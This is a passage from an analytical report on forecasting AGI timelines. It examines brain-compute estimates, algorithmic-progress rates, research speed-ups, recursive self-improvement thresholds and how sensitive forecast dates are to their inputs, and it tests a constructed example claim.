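Seventeen years later, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still called the hardware requirement "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs. The report calculated the requirement for two example models, in 16-bit operations, rather than revising the estimate for every level. In the simpler model, neurons add up incoming signals and fire at a threshold. The other divides each neuron into five compartments with realistic electrical behaviour, and its synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use.

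By these estimates, a single modern AI chip could simulate the brain of a roundworm or a fruit fly, and a small cluster could simulate a mouse's. A human brain would need a very large cluster, but one no larger than xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s at the time and a theoretical peak of about 1e20 operations a second, a hundredth of the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology. The main reason for the gap is probably the number of compartments, since the roadmap's figure of 1e15 is equivalent to 10,000 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues note that highly detailed models could need hundreds per neuron, so a forecaster who cites "electrophysiology" also has to give the number of compartments per neuron.

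Both examples leave out long-term changes in synapses, so the emulated person could not form new memories. They also omit hormone-like signals and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Including these processes would increase the computation, but updating synapses only when signals arrive would cut it by several orders of magnitude, although few brain-simulation tools support this yet.

Memory is a separate limit. The supercomputer El Capitan, at 1.74e18 FLOP/s, is fast enough for the roadmap's spiking network, but the network needs 8,000 terabytes of memory and El Capitan has about 5,400. The speed of reading from memory has also lagged, rising only 1.6-fold every two years while peak computing speed has roughly tripled.

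### The fidelity test

A reader can test a forecast's fidelity assumption by dividing the same hardware by several published requirements and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, has a peak speed of 4e22 dense 8-bit operations a second. The last two columns of the table use a constructed target of 8 billion brains, one for every living person. They show how many years from the end of 2025 the stock would take to reach that target if it grew 3.3-fold or 2.5-fold a year.

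| FLOP/s per brain | Source | Brains in the stock | Years at 3.3-fold | Years at 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 4 billion | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1e15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 40 million | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| 1e17 | Top of Carlsmith's range | 400,000 | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| 1e18 | Roadmap, spiking network | 40,000 | 10.2 | 13.3 |
| 1e22 | Roadmap, electrophysiology | 4 | 17.9 | 23.4 |

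Each tenfold increase in the requirement delays the crossing by 1/log₁₀(g) years, by the formula for T. That is 1.9 years at 3.3-fold growth and 2.5 years at 2.5-fold. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed about five years per factor of ten because they assumed a fixed budget and counted only falling prices, whereas the present stock also grows because companies spend more on chips every year. Fast growth makes a date less sensitive to the fidelity assumption, but Carlsmith's range alone still moves this crossing from mid-2026 to 2034.

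The counts change again if memory is the limit. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and Sharma puts the brain's storage at about 1e15 bytes, so holding one brain would take 12,500 H100s. If the whole stock were H100s, it could hold 1,600 brains at once, although it equals 40 million brains in speed. Brains that all differ would each need their own storage, but this limit is probably too strict for AI, because many copies of one model can share a single stored set of numbers.

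Two researchers have used such counts without deriving a date for AGI from them. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates from chip supply and likely demand that there could be hundreds of millions of AI systems with mind-like traits by the early 2030s, though this figure is uncertain by several factors of ten. He treats the arrival of AGI as a separate event that could upset these projections. Sharma uses brains only as a unit for large amounts of computing, and asks readers to trust the counts only to within a factor of ten.

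### Premise 4 in the constructed claim

After the corrections to its units and launch schedule, the constructed claim's fleet has 4 GW of capacity and performs about 7.6e21 operations a second. That equals 7.6 million brains if each brain requires 1e15 operations a second, 76,000 at 1e17 and 7,600 at 1e18. At the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology, the entire fleet falls short of one brain. At 1e13, it equals 760 million brains, slightly more than the claim started with. A forecaster could therefore undo every earlier correction by choosing the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and nobody could prove the choice wrong.

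Even the original 100 GW gives a very different answer with other reasonable inputs. Sharma assumes that hardware sustains 1e12 operations per joule and that a brain needs 1e16 operations per second. With these figures, 100 GW powers the equivalent of 10 million brains, one seventy-fifth of the number in the claim.

### Does AI have to copy the brain?

Forecasters who prefer low figures have good reasons to ignore most of the roadmap's levels. A laptop can imitate an old games console without simulating the currents in its circuits, because only the bits they represent affect the game. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they assume that the brain also has a level below which detail stops mattering. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the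 rest. Neurons are also noisy and partly redundant, so even modelling each one separately may be unnecessary.

Some evidence suggests that the brain may need more computation. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision, so small events sometimes have large effects. One deep-learning model of a single neuron is so complex that scaling it up to the whole brain would take about 1e21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doubts that such detail is necessary, and points out that it is easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than to show that it is required.

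Defenders can also reply that AI doesn't have to work like a brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains, and language models have become very capable without simulating neurons. This is a good argument against demanding molecular detail, but it removes the reason for treating 1e15 as a threshold. The forecaster would still have to show that somebody will have found the right program by the forecast date.

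Emulating a brain can take a long time even when hardware is plentiful, as the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. It has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. One modern chip is fast enough to simulate it, yet Zanichelli and colleagues report only models that reproduce specific behaviours. Highly predictive models might need almost ten times as many recordings of worm neurons as exist. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away, although an existing cluster could be fast enough for the simplified human models. Copying a brain is a different project from building AGI, so neither case gives a date for AGI, but the worm shows that a linking premise based on speed alone has failed for the simplest brain that scientists have mapped.

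### From running a mind to training one

Estimates based on the brain give the computing speed needed to run a mind that already exists, and Carlsmith says explicitly that training one takes far more computation. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 1e19 to train, a billion times as much. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing itself 4.9 million times, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish fewer than 200,000.

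A forecaster converts an estimate of the brain's computing speed into a training requirement by multiplying it by the time spent learning. Thirty years is about 9.5e8 seconds, so a person's first thirty years at 1e15 FLOP/s take roughly 1e24 FLOP. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. If AI systems learned as efficiently as children, and nothing else were missing, developers would have passed the requirement years ago.

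Suppose instead that an AI system needs a thousand times as much experience as a person. Training it would then take 1e27 FLOP, about what a developer of OpenAI's size could put into one run with its late-2025 chips. If it needs a million times as much, training would take 1e30 FLOP, which the same developer would reach almost six years later if its computation grew 3.3-fold a year. Both cases use the same estimate of the brain's speed, 1e15 FLOP per second, so that estimate can't be used to choose between them. Cotra's Bio Anchors report, which drew on Carlsmith's work, tried to estimate how much more experience an AI system would need.

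### Thresholds taken from AI systems

A forecaster can also derive the threshold from existing AI systems instead of from brains. The AI Futures model, by the forecasters behind AI 2027, does this for a milestone called the automated coder. This is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The forecasters must estimate R, the effective compute required for an automated coder. They can use any of three anchors, task length, revenue or coding uplift, all of which rise as AI systems improve. For task length and revenue, they fit the anchor's past growth to effective compute or to a capability score, choose the value that an automated coder would have, and take R to be the effective compute at which the fitted curve reaches that value. The curve and the chosen value together form the linking premise.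 For coding uplift, they derive R from the model's own account of how AI takes over coding work.

Task length was the original anchor. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. This measures directly what AI systems can do, but it is unclear how long a task an automated coder would have to manage, and the forecasters doubt whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagree about how sharply the trend will curve upwards as effective compute grows, which can change the forecast date greatly.

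Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and the forecasters now give it the most weight. In a simplified version of the model, uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. In the second-quarter update for 2026, one of the three forecasters put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19:

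log(19) / log(2) = 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months = 21 months

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The estimate of current uplift matters much more. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thinks that selection effects biased these results downwards. With a current uplift of 1.04 and the same doubling time, the wait is 44 months.

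The doubling time is based partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift, which went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened it to 3.5 months to allow for an unusually strong model, and the forecaster whose figures appear above chose five months. Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them, which would distort the trend more if the overestimate grew as the tools became more popular than if it stayed constant.

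The revenue anchor uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. That revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. Revenue is easier to check than uplift, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and the share of chips used to serve customers. The forecasters have to guess what a company with an automated coder would earn. They expect revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, a guess that is ten times too low makes the forecast date about 15 months too early.

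One of the forecasters was struck that all three anchors gave nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence for the result, but all three anchors assume the same growth in effective compute, so an error in that assumption would affect all of them. The forecasters also chose many of the inputs by judgement. They tried not to look at the results first, but admit that they may have been biased towards their existing views. One of them saw the simplified model's results before setting his uplift figures. Another thought the model's 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60 per cent. All these forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

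These anchors still have an advantage over brain figures, because new measurements can contradict them within months. If uplift stops doubling, the forecast has to change, but results from 2026 or 2027 are unlikely to show whether a brain needs 1e15 or 1e18 operations a second. An automated coder isn't AGI, so the model uses further assumptions about how quickly automated research would lead from one to the other.

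The constructed claim could use such a threshold instead of its brain count. The satellites would then matter mainly for the effective compute they add to training. The 4 GW fleet would add little more than one large developer could already put into a training run on the ground.

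## Testing the assumed speed-ups

In premise 6 of the constructed claim, AI makes research ten times faster. The forecaster doesn't specify which research, or what it is ten times faster than. "Faster" can refer to at least four changes, each of which affects a forecast differently.

| Change | What improves | What it affects in a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | Operations per second from each chip or dollar | Growth of physical computation |
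| Algorithmic progress | The computation needed for a fixed level of performance | Effective compute, or the requirement R |
| Research assistance | The time a team needs to finish a project | The future rate of algorithmic progress |
| Faster thinking | The time one copy of a model needs to finish a task | The length of any step that a copy must do alone |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly gain in computation per dollar at about 1.3-fold and the gain from algorithms at about 3-fold. Forecasters tend to guess the gains from research assistance and faster thinking, because neither has an agreed yearly rate.

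### Counting the same gain twice

A growth rate for effective compute already includes better chips and better algorithms. The talk slides *AI accelerating AI progress* separate the parts for the past decade. Computation in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year, 1.3-fold from cheaper computation and 3-fold from higher spending, while better algorithms cut the computation needed by about 2.5-fold a year. Together that is

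1.3 × 3 × 2.5 = 9.75

or roughly tenfold a year. Suppose a forecaster starts from this tenfold rate and then multiplies by 1.3 for faster chips and 2.5 for better algorithms. The rate becomes 32.5-fold, and a requirement 1,000 times beyond today's computation seems two years away instead of three. Epoch AI's growth rates in H100-equivalents carry a similar risk, because they already count a faster chip as several H100s.

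Forecasters can easily count the speed-up from AI research assistance twice. AI tools already help researchers improve algorithms, so any rate of algorithmic progress measured in 2025 or 2026 includes that help. Suppose algorithms would improve threefold a year without AI, and AI doubles the pace. Researchers then fit two years of progress into one, which gives 3 × 3, or ninefold. A forecaster who measures this ninefold rate and applies the doubling again gets 81-fold.

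A research speed-up therefore multiplies the exponent. If research ran ten times faster and improvements stayed as easy to find, a threefold yearly gain would become a gain of 3^10, or about 59,000-fold. A forecaster who multiplied the yearly gain by ten would get 30-fold. The constructed claim doesn't specify either calculation.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

One method is to pick a level of performance and find the least computation that reaches it each year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The computation needed to match it fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. But Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that choosing an easy or a difficult level could change such estimates by around a factor of ten.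 Progress looks slower at an easy level because early models can reach it with a little more computation.

The usual figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a statistical analysis of hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. The computation needed for a fixed result halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year that is usually rounded to threefold. The analysis covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

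Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a different method. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, then assumed that

capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

where k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from families of Meta's Llama models, because the members of each family share their methods and differ mainly in size. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their central values are 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k:

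e^(0.297/0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 6

Ho, Denain and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 for this sixfold rate. Much of the uncertainty comes from k, which they could estimate from only three model families. Estimated progress is fourfold a year using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. They trust the Llama 3.1 result less, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each capability level, fits a line through each model that reached it with less computation than any before. The median slope gives 16-fold progress a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement of which levels matter most gives 60-fold. The author expected about 20-fold over the following year, with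 an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

These higher rates measure how fast developers catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. A developer catching up can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers, and may tune its model to well-known benchmarks. Nobody has reached AGI, so a forecast of its date needs the rate at which algorithms extend the frontier. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists this distinction among the things that effective compute leaves out.

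In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) measured progress by the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. They calculated how much effective compute must have grown to explain the increase in task length, then subtracted the growth in physical computation.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching a 2012 image model, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
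| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of tasks, including later training stages | 3.5-fold (about 2 to 37) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark score at the frontier | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with levels already reached, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

A forecaster who needs a single range for the frontier could use the two- to sixfold estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), though that report takes it from a 2024 study. Anyone who uses the 60-fold figure should explain why a rate for catching up applies to a level nobody has reached.

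### Gains that depend on scale

All of these rates treat better algorithms as a multiplier that works equally well for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations cut the computation needed 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying their separately measured gains gives 21.7-fold. Even with published estimates for the innovations they couldn't test, the total stayed below 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 analysis estimated for 2012 to 2023.

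Scale explains most of this gap. Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM, an older type of network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one, and would reach several hundred-fold at 2023 training budgets if the trend continued. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data account for 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest models had only 29 million adjustable numbers, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the sizes they tested.

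The measured rate also depends on which older algorithm is the baseline. For example, a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design, a mixture of experts, appears to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs of the same budget. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so against that baseline the yearly improvement is zero. A developer who only bought more chips could therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress by using LSTMs as the baseline.

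If these results hold for current methods, a forecaster can't slow the growth of chips and leave algorithmic progress unchanged. An extreme version appears in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

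Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt such a hard limit. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large training runs because their clusters kept growing. With a fixed cluster, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up to the scaling experiments, Gundlach still finds progress of about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same.

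### Speeding up part of the work

AI can make many research tasks much faster without having the same effect on the whole project. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors, gives the overall speed-up S:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Here p is the share of the original time that gets faster, and k is how many times faster it gets. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI speeds up 80 of them tenfold. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days and is 100/28, or about 3.6, times as fast. If AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can't exceed fivefold.

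| Share of original time sped up | Fourfold | Tenfold | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |

To make research ten times faster overall, AI would have to speed up all of it tenfold, or do 90 per cent of it instantly.

The share p has to be based on how researchers spent their time before AI helped. In the 28-day project, the accelerated work takes up only 8 days, or 29 per cent, so a survey of how researchers divide their time now would underestimate p. Amdahl's law also assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. If coding takes almost no time, they may choose projects that need a lot of code, and AI would then speed up their work more than the formula predicts.

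Experiments make up a large part of the remaining work. Writing the code faster doesn't shorten a 100-day training run. Better planning could reduce the number of runs, but nobody knows by how much. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one attempt to estimate how far extra research labour can replace computing power for experiments was inconclusive.

### What AI developers report

AI companies publish several figures that forecasters could mistake for S. Anthropic has reported that each of its engineers added about eight times as many lines of code to its software per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code measure volume, and AI may write longer code for the same result. Even if engineers finished coding eight times as fast, a project in which coding had taken 40 per cent of the time would go only about 1.5 times as fast.

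OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, gives some evidence about larger pieces of work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors completed code requiring very high effort on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. This fourfold increase doesn't mean that total output quadrupled, because contributors still completed such code on only about one working day in twelve.

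Surveys are a more direct way to ask about productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4- to 2-fold, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR trial of early-2025 tools found that AI made experienced programmers slower. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on people's own estimates alone.

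### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

Better AI could speed up the research that produces better AI, and the gains could compound. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. The product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

(return to research) × (research gain per capability point) × (capability gain from better algorithms) > 1

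They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

The actual gain appears to be lower than 15 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. At 15 per cent a point, researchers would have become more than nine times as productive since then. If they are now four times as productive, each point multiplies productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9 per cent. If they are twice as productive, which is METR's upper figure, the gain is about 4 per cent a point.

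This comparison is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else changed, the return to research would be log(6)/log(3), or 1.63, and the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent, the same as the estimated gain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole development process, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. The finding that the loop is too weak is therefore tentative, though the fourfold productivity figure used to estimate the gain is probably generous.

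Someone who expects a large speed-up can also reply that 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 11 of those 16 points and doubled again over the last five. Each of the last five points would then have multiplied productivity by 2^(1/5), a gain of about 15 per cent, which matches the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain per point is probably rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

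The best evidence for this reply is recent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. AI systems also generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028.

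AI systems may run out of easy improvements. When METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, the agents found cheap gains at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

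The gains could also stay narrow, with AI becoming extremely good at tasks that have quick, reliable checks, such as making code run faster, but improving more slowly at work where success is hard to judge. AGI as defined here has to do nearly all cognitive work, so faster progress in algorithms alone wouldn't establish a date. But AGI doesn't require a self-sustaining loop, since ordinary progress or a one-time research speed-up could be enough.

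### More chips give more copies

The fourth meaning of "faster" is a mind that thinks faster than a person. In devrandom's example, one H100 runs 50 copies of a model at 40 tokens a second each. A second H100 would let the developer run 100 copies at that speed, but it wouldn't make each copy faster. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so other copies can't work ahead on the same answer.

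A developer can make each copy of a model run faster by giving it more of the hardware, but then fewer copies can run. Splitting a model across more chips helps only until the chips spend much of their time exchanging data. A forecaster who assumes both the maximum number of copies and the maximum speed for each is counting the same chips twice.

Clock speed is an even worse measure of thinking speed. A chip's clock ticks around two billion times a second and an average brain cell fires about once a second or less, but the ratio between them doesn't show how much faster AI thinks. At 40 tokens a second, a chip with that clock speed goes through 50 million ticks for each token that a given copy produces. Tokens per second can mislead too, because a model may write thousands of tokens to solve a problem that a person solves at a glance, or answer in seconds a question that takes a person all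 day. The useful comparison is how long a model and a person take to finish the same task to the same standard.

Extra copies help most with work that researchers can divide, such as testing a thousand small variations, and less when each experiment depends on the last one's result. Economists often represent this by raising the number of researchers to a power λ, usually between 0 and 1. If λ were 0.5, a tenfold speed-up would take 100 times as many researchers of the same quality. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, thinks models of an intelligence explosion are missing a parameter for how well research can be divided among many workers. In a July 2026 article cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), he argues that limits on dividing research could delay explosive progress even after AI has automated it.

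### Premise 6 in the constructed claim

A forecaster has to rewrite premise 6 before testing it, for example as "with the same chips, researchers using AI improve algorithms ten times as fast as they would without it". If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, these researchers would cut the computation needed for a fixed result to a third every five weeks.

The best evidence would be a controlled experiment in which some teams use AI and others don't, all have equal computing budgets, and the organisers count finished improvements instead of lines of code. The experiment would also have to show that the speed-up lasts, because a few months of easy gains could at first look like a lasting speed-up.

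A tenfold speed-up should also show up in measures of AI capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, with about 0.3 of that coming from algorithms. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and the contribution from chips stayed at 0.25, models would gain about 3.25 points a year, about six times the earlier rate. In simulations, the researchers' method detected even a doubling of the rate within two to three months, but gave false alarms in 38 per cent of cases where nothing had changed. In real data, it found a near doubling in spring 2024. The researchers link the faster progress since then to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so an acceleration alone doesn't show that AI is doing the research.

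None of the published figures supports a tenfold speed-up so far. In a survey that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029, and skilled forecasters gave 8 per cent. Those forecasts predate most of the evidence from 2026 and may be too low, but the constructed claim needs a tenfold speed-up. If 80 per cent of research sped up fourfold, which is Anthropic's figure, and the rest stayed the same, the overall speed-up would be 2.5-fold, and even that is probably generous. With no diminishing returns, a 2.5-fold speed-up would turn a threefold yearly gain into about 16-fold, while the tenfold speed-up in the original premise would turn it into about 59,000-fold.

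The forecaster also has to say where the AI researchers run. If they run on the satellites, they use some of the same chips that premise 5 counts as brains, and they can't speed up research until the satellites are working. If they run on the ground, the speed-up doesn't depend on the satellites and belongs in a separate forecast.

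## Measuring how far the date moves when the inputs change

A tenfold error in one input may move a forecast date by a year, while a modest error in another moves it by eight. Correcting the inputs separately, as in premises 1 to 6 of the constructed claim, doesn't show which errors matter most. A reader can find out in five steps:

1. List every input and give it a low, a middle and a high value, each with a source.
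2. Calculate the date using all the middle values.
3. Move one input to its low value and then to its high value, leave the others alone, and write down how far the date moves.
4. Rank the inputs by the number of years they move the date.
5. Vary all the inputs together, preferably by having a computer try thousands of random combinations.

### Crossing dates for three requirements

The largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP, which can serve as the starting value for the end of 2025. The table shows how many years the largest run would then take to reach each of three requirements if effective compute grew threefold or tenfold a year.

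| Requirement in FLOP | Multiple of the starting value | Years at 3-fold | Years at 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e28 | 20 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 1e30 | 2,000 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| 1e34 | 20 million | 15.3 | 7.3 |

The requirements are illustrative, and nobody has shown that any of them is enough for AGI. They assume 2025 algorithms, and later algorithmic improvements count as growth.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls tenfold annual growth in effective compute a conservative estimate. If training runs stopped getting larger, better algorithms alone would provide roughly threefold growth a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that training computation could grow 125-fold by 2030. If that growth takes five years and algorithms improve two- to sixfold a year, effective compute grows 5- to 16-fold a year.

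In the crossing formula, T = log(R/A) / log(g), each tenfold increase in the requirement R adds the same amount to the wait, 2.1 years at threefold growth and one year at tenfold. The growth rate g is in the denominator, so changing it scales the whole wait, and an error in it matters more when the gap between R and A is larger. Going from tenfold to threefold growth multiplies every wait by 2.1, which adds 1.4 years for a requirement of 1e28 and 8 years for 1e34.

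### Changing one input at a time

A fuller test splits growth into larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs grow fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. It then reaches a requirement of 1e30 in 3.1 years, early in 2029. The next table starts from these values and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Wait in years | Date moves by |
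|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 1e28 | 1e30 | 1e34 | 1.2 to 6.8 | 5.6 years |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 2-fold | 3-fold | 6-fold | 2.4 to 3.7 | 1.3 years |
| Yearly growth of training runs | 2.5-fold | 4-fold | 6-fold | 2.6 to 3.8 | 1.1 years |
| Starting value | 2.5e26 | 5e26 | 1e27 | 2.8 to 3.3 | 0.6 years |

The low growth rate for training runs is Epoch AI's (2026) figure for how fast the computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing. The middle rate comes from *From AGI to ASI*, and the high rate is the top of Epoch AI's interval for frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* marks several of its estimates as speculative. One of these, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, runs from 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP, so the table allows the same fourfold range for the starting value.

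The requirement moves the date most, and it is the only input in the table without a source. Its rank depends on the width of its range. If someone showed that the requirement lay between 3e29 and 3e30, it would move the date by only 0.9 years and rank third.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) applies this kind of test to METR's estimates of how long a task AI systems can complete. The starting estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, is about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts it by 40 per cent, to just over 7 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves to the link between task length and success lowers the estimates for recent models by up to 35 per cent. Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower them by 30 per cent, though METR can't rule out anything from zero to 60. The choice of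 tasks matters most, often changing the estimates by a factor of two in either direction.

Large changes to the task-length estimate move the date only a little. If task length doubles every 89 to 131 days, as METR's recent data suggest, cutting the estimate by 40 per cent delays any later milestone by two to three months, and halving it delays the milestone by three to four.

### Varying the inputs together

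Changing one input at a time doesn't show how the inputs combine. Changing the gain from algorithms moves the date by 1.3 years when the requirement is 1e30, but by 2.8 years when it is 1e34. Three values each for the requirement, the gain from algorithms and the growth of training runs make 27 combinations, with waits from 0.8 to 10.4 years. Dropping the three shortest and the three longest waits leaves a range of 1.1 to 6.8 years, or early 2027 to late 2032. The shortest wait ended in November 2026, so a forecaster who prefers that combination has to say whether AGI arrived then.

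A simulation recalculates the date with perhaps 10,000 random draws of the inputs. If 3,000 of the results fall before 2030, the estimated chance of a crossing before 2030 is 30 per cent. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* combines a compute requirement, algorithmic progress, investment and the cost of computation into a probability for each year. Its default settings give a high probability that transformative AI will be developed by 2050. Like any crossing date, these probabilities depend on the linking premise.

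Random draws can mislead if the computer draws each input separately while the real quantities rise and fall together. Researchers improve algorithms partly through experiments that need chips, so slow growth in computation probably comes with slow progress in algorithms. In the example, both growth inputs are at their lowest in one combination out of nine. If low values always went together, this would happen in one case out of three, making the longest wait for a requirement of 1e30, 4.7 years, three times as likely. The shortest wait would also become more likely. The requirement may also be linked to growth, because investors could cut spending if AI systems kept disappointing them.

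### Choosing the years to fit

A forecaster usually gets a growth rate by fitting a line to past data, and the result depends on the first year included. METR's *Time horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for task length over three periods. The last two columns extend each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and managed tasks of about 320 minutes. They count a working month as 160 hours and a working year as 2,000 hours.

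| Models included | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | August 2027 | Late 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | Late 2027 |

The choice of period moves the first milestone by about a year and a half and the second by two and a half years. Neither milestone is a date for AGI, because METR's tasks are mostly in software and a 50 per cent success rate is far too low for most jobs.

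The rate also depends on the set of tasks. With METR's earlier set, the doubling time was 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024. The new set has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, but people have completed only 5 of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the lengths of the rest. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original study's main authors, says that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

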